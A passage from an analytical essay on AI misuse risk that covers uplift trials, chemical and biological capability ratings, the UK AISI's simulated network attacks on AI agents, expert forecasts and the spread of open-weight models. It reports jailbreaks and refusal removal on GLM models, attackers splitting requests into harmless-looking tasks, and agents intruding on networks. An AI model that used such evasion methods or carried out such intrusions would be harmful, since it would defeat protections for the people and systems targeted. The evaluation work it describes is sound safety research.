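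The same essay says that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success at inventing something new is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Yet a group with scientists, like Aum Shinrikyo, may be closer to causing mass casualties than a person with no training. A study of novices could therefore find almost no uplift even if a model greatly helped the people most able to use it.

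### Known weapons and novel weapons

Developers decide how dangerous their models are without waiting for laboratory trials. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two levels of capability for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second level, CB-2, could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

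Anthropic had already applied this distinction in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two versions of one model. It treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ratings in July, and Mythos 5.1 received them in September, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

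The CB-1 rating can be consistent with the laboratory trial's results because the two concern different models and different people. Someone with a basic technical background may know more than the trial's novices did, and Mythos 5.1 is about a year newer than the models they used. The rating is also a judgement about risk, which Anthropic makes partly to decide on safeguards, rather than a measurement of how many people could make a known weapon with the model's help.

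CB-2 matters for both dangers of personal AGI, unequal power and mass-casualty misuse. A shortage of experts holds back governments and well-funded groups as well as lone attackers, but these organisations already have laboratories and staff. A model that replaced the missing experts would probably help these organisations first and widen the power gap between them and everyone else. A lone attacker would still need facilities and practical skill. A novel weapon could also defeat defences prepared against known weapons.

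Some of the evidence for Anthropic's CB-2 decision is thin. In an outside review of the September finding, MCNAIR notes that the finding depends heavily on experts and non-experts who tested the model and found its strategic judgement and technical guidance lacking. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. With so few testers, one person's background or skill at prompting could affect the result. According to its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had also already revised its threshold for novel weapons, so the June and September findings may not rest on exactly the same test.

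On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biological research that only approved organisations may use, and rated it High but not Critical for biological and chemical risk. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. OpenAI cautions that its tests measure particular abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

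Safeguards can make a test substantially understate a model's capability. On questions about biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent and scored 63.3 per cent, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent and scored 78.3 per cent. Since the two models have identical parameters, the gap reflects differences in their safeguards rather than in their underlying knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal by GPT-Rosalind-6 as correct, its score rose to 85 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

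Testing a model with its safeguards on is the right way to predict what an ordinary customer can get today, while testing it with them off is more informative about someone who has bypassed them, stolen the model's parameters or received special access. Safeguards may give incomplete protection even when they are on. In the desk study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

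### The UK's simulated network attack

AI systems need much less human help with a cyberattack, because they can do most of the work directly on a computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test this. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

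AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.

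Ten attempts are too few for an exact comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap of at least three successes would arise by chance about 37 per cent of the time. Other results make a real improvement more likely. The later version completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend.

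The simulation tests an AI system working alone, with no control group, so it doesn't strictly measure uplift. The system's success rate is a rough guide to how much it could help someone who couldn't break into a network at all. A professional might gain mainly in speed. The result understates what a rich holder could do, because AISI limited the computing used in each attempt and found that models were still improving at the limit.

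However, AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. The simulation had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Defenders matter a great deal when an attacker can try repeatedly, because one who noticed the first failure might block later attempts. Without that interference, an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success each time would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but says it can't tell whether the model could defeat a well-defended one.

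### From a captured network to deaths

Taking over a company's computers doesn't normally kill anyone. As with the Mexican water utility, an attacker would still have to reach the physical equipment and get past manual controls and safety checks. To kill thousands, he would probably have to do this at many sites or keep an essential service down for a long time while engineers tried to restore it.

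"Cooling Tower" is closer to that kind of attack because it focuses on operational technology. In April the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office systems, so AISI could not judge how well it would handle the industrial ones. The later version's three successes show that an AI system can get through such a network when nobody is defending it, but not how much physical damage would follow or whether anyone would die.

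The AI capabilities that cyber tests measure are therefore easier to use for theft or economic damage than for killing people. A cyberattack could cause more than $1 billion in damage, the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, without injuring anyone.

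## What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers ask experts and forecasters to estimate the probability of a catastrophe because uplift experiments can't measure it. Their estimates range from a fraction of a per cent a year to about one in five over five years, largely because the questions differ.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone else's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

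For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might result by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These are the average probabilities they gave to a catastrophe:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
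|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Concentration of power | 18 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Competition between developers | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Misaligned AI | About 17 per cent | 9 per cent |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as weapons design and deception, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI-assisted biological attack could fall under either heading, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

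The experts were almost as worried about concentrated power as about weapons and cyberattacks. The 95 per cent intervals, 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power and 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for attacks, overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, they picked these two most often, at 23.5 per cent for power and 26.8 per cent for attacks.

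The experts expected "pragmatic" mitigation to cut both risks by about two fifths. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left that term vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. One expert said concentrated power may be the hardest risk to reduce, because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

The 21 per cent figure includes catastrophes that kill far fewer than a million people, because the study also counts losses of more than $100 billion and intangible harms such as lasting authoritarian rule. A cyberattack that ruined several banks and killed nobody might qualify. The weapons category also includes autonomous weapons that states build for themselves. The study is reasonable evidence that specialists take both dangers seriously, but it contains no estimate of what one person with a personal AGI might do.

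The panel may also have been unusually worried. Only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track took part, and people who study a risk may be more alarmed by it than others. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about politics and world events.

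### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, asked a narrower question in 2025. It wanted to know the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI systems gained particular abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median estimates included these:

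| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4 per cent |

The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3 per cent if the yearly risk stayed at 0.3 per cent, and about 14 per cent if it stayed at 1.5 per cent. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

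With the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their strongest models' parameters private and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help. Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove nearly 90% of the added risk. Their estimate assumes the measures work as intended, and it doesn't separate the companies' contribution from that of the screening.

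AI has already reached one of the stated capabilities. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists on the troubleshooting test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also reached another, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. But nobody appears to have shown that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the laboratory trial of 153 novices, only about 5 per cent of those with AI completed three core tasks that were less demanding than making the virus.

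It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5 per cent a year, because an expert who expected AI to pass the troubleshooting test after 2030 may have imagined a system that was also much better than o3 at everything else. The early pass may mean that AI is advancing faster than experts thought, that the test is a weaker measure of real laboratory work than they thought, or both.

A later survey by the same institute gives some support to the second explanation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Superforecasters came closest, at 16 per cent, while the virologists predicted 40 per cent.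 So experts had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test but overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory.

The same 77 people put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, even though o3 had already matched the virologists and this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. They were a different panel from the one that made the earlier estimate, so this isn't a direct test of it. Of the 65 who later learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecasts, 9 raised them and 30 kept them the same. The median fell to 0.2 per cent.

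Estimates varied widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. The question also covered accidental releases, so even an accurate answer would overstate the risk from deliberate attacks.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers separately. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also does well in a study of how much it helps people plan and carry out an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, an increase the paper equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. This implies that an average epidemic would kill about two million people. The estimate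 depends as much on the size of the epidemic as on its probability, and both are very uncertain.

### The Munich tabletop exercise

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which 14 senior leaders and experts discussed a fictional attack as it unfolded. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes how an extremist group in the invented country of Ankovia poses as a biotechnology start-up, uses specialised AI tools to engineer a virus and releases it, killing 60 million people.

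The organisers revealed the scenario in three stages, with 821 deaths in July 2026, 9,715 in August, and 60,206,021 by August 2027. The last figure looks precise because it came from an epidemiological model built for the exercise, but it is not a forecast. The organisers decided how dangerous the virus was, that no treatment existed and when a vaccine would arrive, and other assumptions could have produced a far smaller or larger toll.

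Participants called the scenario plausible, and several said security professionals worry about such events despite assuming they are unlikely. However, the exercise could not test whether the attack would fail, because the organisers had decided in advance that it would succeed. Adding detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though each detail makes it less likely that events will happen exactly that way.

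Newspapers can lose details like these when they retell the story. *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea*, a Romanian article in Adevărul based on reporting by The Telegraph, makes clear that the scenario is fictional but says researchers found it "very plausible", which is stronger than the wording in NTI's own report.

The participants' disagreements are more informative than the death toll. They broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could currently make such a virus and that AI might soon put it within reach of others, but some said an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. One participant thought AI might give non-state groups more help with attacks, because they lack expertise, and states more help with defence, because they can already get it. The fictional group had trained virologists and plenty of money, so it resembled Aum Shinrikyo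 much more than the disturbed loner in Amodei's argument.

### The case against catastrophe estimates

In a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two writers argued that predictions of AI catastrophe repeat familiar mistakes. They say they have no special expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers examining claims of environmental catastrophe. They advise readers to look hard at the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk".

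This criticism applies readily to estimates of AI-assisted attacks, because they depend on two poorly known quantities, the rate of attempts and the chance of success. If each could be off by a factor of ten, the estimate could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. A survey median such as 0.3 per cent summarises people's guesses about these quantities but does not reduce the uncertainty about them.

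The essay also argues that new risks usually look much like old ones and that workable remedies are more readily available than either alarmists or their critics suppose. An AI-assisted biological attack would still be a biological attack, and the attacker would still have to obtain materials and avoid detection. This is a good reason not to assume that AI makes existing protections useless, but a less convincing reason to expect the risk to stay about the same size. If AI enabled a thousand times as many people to attempt a familiar crime, protections designed for a few attempts might fail.

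A Breakthrough Journal article does take misuse seriously, and argues that the fixation on human extinction and on machines with their own motives has distracted people from what governments, criminals and other groups could do with AI. As an example, it cites a RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

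Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the harm a model can do depends on context the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether the email is for advertising or fraud. The spies who used Claude in 2025 exploited this by splitting their attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

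If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, testing a model alone can't show how likely a catastrophe is. The same model would be more dangerous in a country where anyone can buy synthetic DNA without checks than in one where sellers screen every order. They therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that a biological attack depends on many later steps, including getting materials and applying practical know-how, and that governments can intervene in those steps now.

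They also object to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their view that such probabilities aren't grounded in data the way insurance prices are. An insurer can count fires across millions of houses, but nobody has comparable records of what people do with a personal AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true level might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the label to catastrophic misalignment but not to misuse, so it would be wrong to cite them as dismissing AI-assisted terrorism.

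The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits constrain its progress. It also objects to putting speculative risks in a category of their own. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* describes biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that events have overtaken, or soon will overtake, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion.

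The dispute over how fast AI spreads matters less for misuse than for jobs because, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their wrong predictions about persuasion are a reason to doubt their judgement of what AI will be able to do, but those errors don't make the materials for an attack easier to get. Experts mainly disagree about how much of today's safety comes from obstacles that better AI cannot remove. In the 2025 laboratory trial, such obstacles stopped most novices, with or without AI.

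### How much weight the estimates deserve

People learn to forecast accurately partly by finding out when they were wrong. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback, seem particularly good at judging their own uncertainty. It also reports that practised forecasters on the Metaculus website appear to have beaten experts in infectious disease modelling on several questions about COVID-19.

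Nobody gets that kind of practice with epidemics started by attackers. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. Both expect any given year to pass without an epidemic, so one such year is almost no evidence of who is right. It would take about 190 of them to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by five to one, but by then at least 100,000 people would have died.

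Forecasts of less remote events are easier to check. The respondents in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it. Policymakers can use answers like these to decide in advance which results should lead to stricter safeguards.

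Rough estimates can also help with decisions that don't depend on the exact number. Suppose an outbreak would kill 100,000 people and some precaution would prevent it entirely. At a yearly risk of 0.005 per cent, the precaution would save five lives a year on average, and at 1 per cent it would save 1,000. A precaution that causes only minor inconvenience might be worth adopting at either figure, but a major restriction, such as keeping personal AGI from most of the public, might be justified only near the higher one. Forecasters disagree too much to establish whether the risk is that high.

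## How long before dangerous capabilities spread, and what delays them

The safeguards that experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey found promising would require AI companies to keep their strongest models' parameters private. Some companies do, but others publish models almost as strong a few months later, and anyone with the hardware can then run them without safeguards. The lead time is the period between when someone first reaches a capability and when it becomes widely available.

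### How cheaper computing spreads a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance, p, as the result of two conversions. Hardware converts a budget of i dollars into a number of computing operations, and training methods convert those operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both conversions improve over time, so the cost of any given performance falls and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they usually reach new capabilities first.

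Suppose a company that spends heavily to stay ahead is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability. A smaller company can afford such a model later, and eventually so can a private individual, but by then the leader has a much stronger one. Both dangers of personal AGI can therefore exist at once, because an individual may be able to kill many people while the leader still has far more power than anyone else.

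Suppose the first training run costs $100 million. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same performance costs about $1.2 million after four years, because 3^4 is 81. If it improves sixfold a year, the cost falls to about $77,000 over the same period. An individual with $10,000 would have to wait about eight years at the slower rate and about five at the faster one.

Published estimates of how fast training costs fall are very uncertain. Two examples in Pilz and colleagues' paper imply that the cost of reaching a given performance falls by a factor of three to four each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that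 better methods halve the computing needed for language models about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If the amount of computing a dollar buys also doubles every two years, that interval implies that the $100 million run would cost between $32,000 and $2.3 million after four years.

Some dangerous capabilities may spread with little delay because they take relatively little computing to develop. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. A university laboratory could potentially build a specialised biological tool of that size from the start.

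### How far open-weight models trail

If individuals had to wait for training costs to fall, there would usually be years of warning before one could train a dangerous general-purpose model. Dangerous capabilities spread in only months when a developer publishes its model, because others can use it without paying for the training.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it used an index that combines many benchmarks to find the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's strongest open-weight model. The test favoured open models, which had to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of resampled datasets. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

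Even six months may underestimate the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers also have their strongest models for some time before releasing them, and may never release some, so the first holder can be further ahead than comparisons of released models suggest.

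Several groups have measured the lag in cyber capabilities separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but only those released nearly seven months earlier on long attacks against simulated networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with a different index. The result does not suggest that the gap had kept narrowing.

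An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did. But in a test of exploiting flaws in a web browser, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

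GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer to matching Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders to give them a head start. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The defenders' head start on this task therefore lasted about four months, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3.

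*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released.

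Ergo's score matched that of Claude Fable 5, whose underlying model Anthropic had rated CB-1 for the help it could give with known weapons. The matching scores don't show that Ergo can give the same help, because Raschka's comparison uses a general index, and two models with equal overall scores can differ greatly in biology. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. But it would be unsafe to assume that only closed models will be able to give this kind of help for years to come.

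### From data centres to home computers

Not everyone can run a published model. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software foundation Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

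Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best systems within a year. If that still holds, a capability that first appears in a closed model would reach large open-weight models in three to seven months and models that run on a good home computer in about a year. Nobody appears to have tested whether small models catch up as quickly in dangerous biological or cyber skills as they do on general benchmarks.

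An attacker doesn't have to wait until he can run a model at home, because he can rent computers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they resembled. Unlike using his own machine, renting leaves a payment record, and the company that owns the computers could cut him off if it noticed what he was doing.

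### Why nobody can take a published model back

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and close suspicious accounts. If someone finds a way round these safeguards, the company can fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A company that publishes a model's parameters gives up nearly all of this control. The model keeps its refusal training, but AISI says that people who have the parameters can often reverse that training easily.

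Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its parameters, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the unaltered model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

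GLM-5.2 had done better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks. But it never refused to build an exploit when the task had no obviously malicious purpose, and it answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did. CAISI left the model's refusal training intact, so a determined user could get at least this much from it.

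A developer that discovers a danger after publication can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A later version with better safeguards doesn't help either, because an attacker can keep using the old one.

### The case for publishing anyway

Defenders of open release argue that it benefits far more people than it endangers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone. Large companies had little reason to offer either service. Both examples involve small, specialised models, so they are a good argument against restricting all open models but do little to justify publishing the most capable ones.

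A stronger argument for publishing capable models is that it makes people less dependent on a few firms. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that when Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application that used them had to switch or stop working. People with their own copy of a model don't have to worry about this, or about a company that raises its prices or dislikes their politics. Open release is therefore one of the few measures that directly narrow the power gap between ordinary people and AI companies.

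But the same independence means that no company can close a murderer's account. That independence is also limited, because few people can run the largest models and everyone still relies on a small number of developers for the next version. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on one popular marketplace in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The performance effect also means that the leading companies can stay ahead even if everyone else gets the previous model for free.

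Open models also make the market more competitive. Three years ago, performance similar to that of GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), and it now costs about $0.40, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models, but it campaigns for openness, and better hardware and methods would have lowered prices anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. Rival companies could also compete on price by hosting models without publishing them.

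Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders scrutinize it. AISI relies on open-weight models for some safety research that requires access to the parameters. Yet none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data, so outsiders can't easily check what the models learned from. Pilz and colleagues mention a compromise in which developers give independent researchers controlled access to a model without publishing it. This would preserve much of the scrutiny, but the developer or a regulator would choose the researchers.

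Finally, defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that quickly.

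The best argument for caution is that a developer who holds back a model for six months can still publish it, with users losing only those six months, whereas a developer who publishes too early can't undo the mistake. This supports delaying the few models that tests show to be dangerous, but not a general ban, which would make everyone dependent on closed companies in order to stop a small number of releases.

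### Which delays make a difference

A capability spreads by whichever route is fastest. As a simplification,

lead time = min(T_publication, T_theft, T_training)

where each T is the time until that route makes the capability widely available. Suppose that somebody will publish a comparable model after 5 months, a thief will leak the original after 12, and most interested groups could train their own after 60. Security that doubled the time to a leak would then gain nothing. If open-weight developers waited another five months, the lead time would double to 10 months. If they agreed never to publish, it would rise only to 12, and better security would start to matter.

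Publishing a model's parameters is currently the fastest way for most capabilities to spread, so tests before open release could make the most difference. In practice they often don't, as happened with Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot published the parameters anyway. The test gave defenders a few days' notice but did not delay the release. A test can delay release only if the developer commits in advance to withholding a model that gets a certain result, or a government requires it. Mozilla says that Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover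 open models so far.

Developers could also remove dangerous material from the training data, leaving less for an attacker to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text relevant to biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. This is the most promising evidence that a safeguard can survive a model's publication. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were tiny by current standards. A much stronger model might work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering also seems less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because finding software flaws takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit or repair them.

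### Protecting models from theft and copying

Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the most capable models. A 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to do so and set out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. In February 2023 Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had leaked them online, where anyone could download them. In 2026 the Russian-speaking extortionist in Anthropic's report tried to access an unreleased Claude model but failed.

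Securing a model's weights matters most when nobody intends to publish them and the model is well ahead of any open equivalent. It also helps prevent thieves from gaining a capability that others may not know they have, even if they never share the stolen model.

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If true, this would help explain how followers catch up so quickly. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5, less than six months after GPT-5 came out and with about an eleventh of the training compute. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a reduction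 that large should take more than two years. But Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative, and a focus on public benchmarks could account for part of the result. If distillation is important, companies could lengthen the lead time by detecting customers who collect answers on a large scale, or by not releasing their best models to the public.

### Chip controls and non-proliferation

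Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Having fewer chips should make it slower to train a strong model and limit how many copies someone can run. The evidence that the controls have delayed the spread of dangerous capabilities is weak. Chinese developers have still published most of the leading open-weight models, and Amazon, which has no trouble obtaining chips, was further behind than Moonshot in December. This comparison doesn't show how strong the Chinese models would have been without the controls, and Amazon may have put less effort into its open model.

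Smuggling has weakened export controls on AI chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Chinese companies also make their own chips. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. If that is true, the controls affect how much computing a Chinese developer can afford more than whether it can build a competitive model.

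Chip tracking would make smuggling harder. A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply must come from nearby. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make tracking part of a wider policy of non-proliferation. They want governments to account for advanced chips much as they do for fissile material, and AI companies to protect their models' parameters from theft and misuse. They argue that even rival states share an interest in this, because none wants terrorists to have the most dangerous systems.

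That common interest is real, but AI is much harder to contain than plutonium, because models can be downloaded and the computing power needed to train one to a given level of capability halves every eight months. Non-proliferation would work best on the training of new models, which takes thousands of chips in one place. It would do little to stop a lone attacker from using a model already published. For as long as it succeeded, it would also widen the power gap by leaving the strongest systems with a few states and companies.

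### Proposals to slow the frontier

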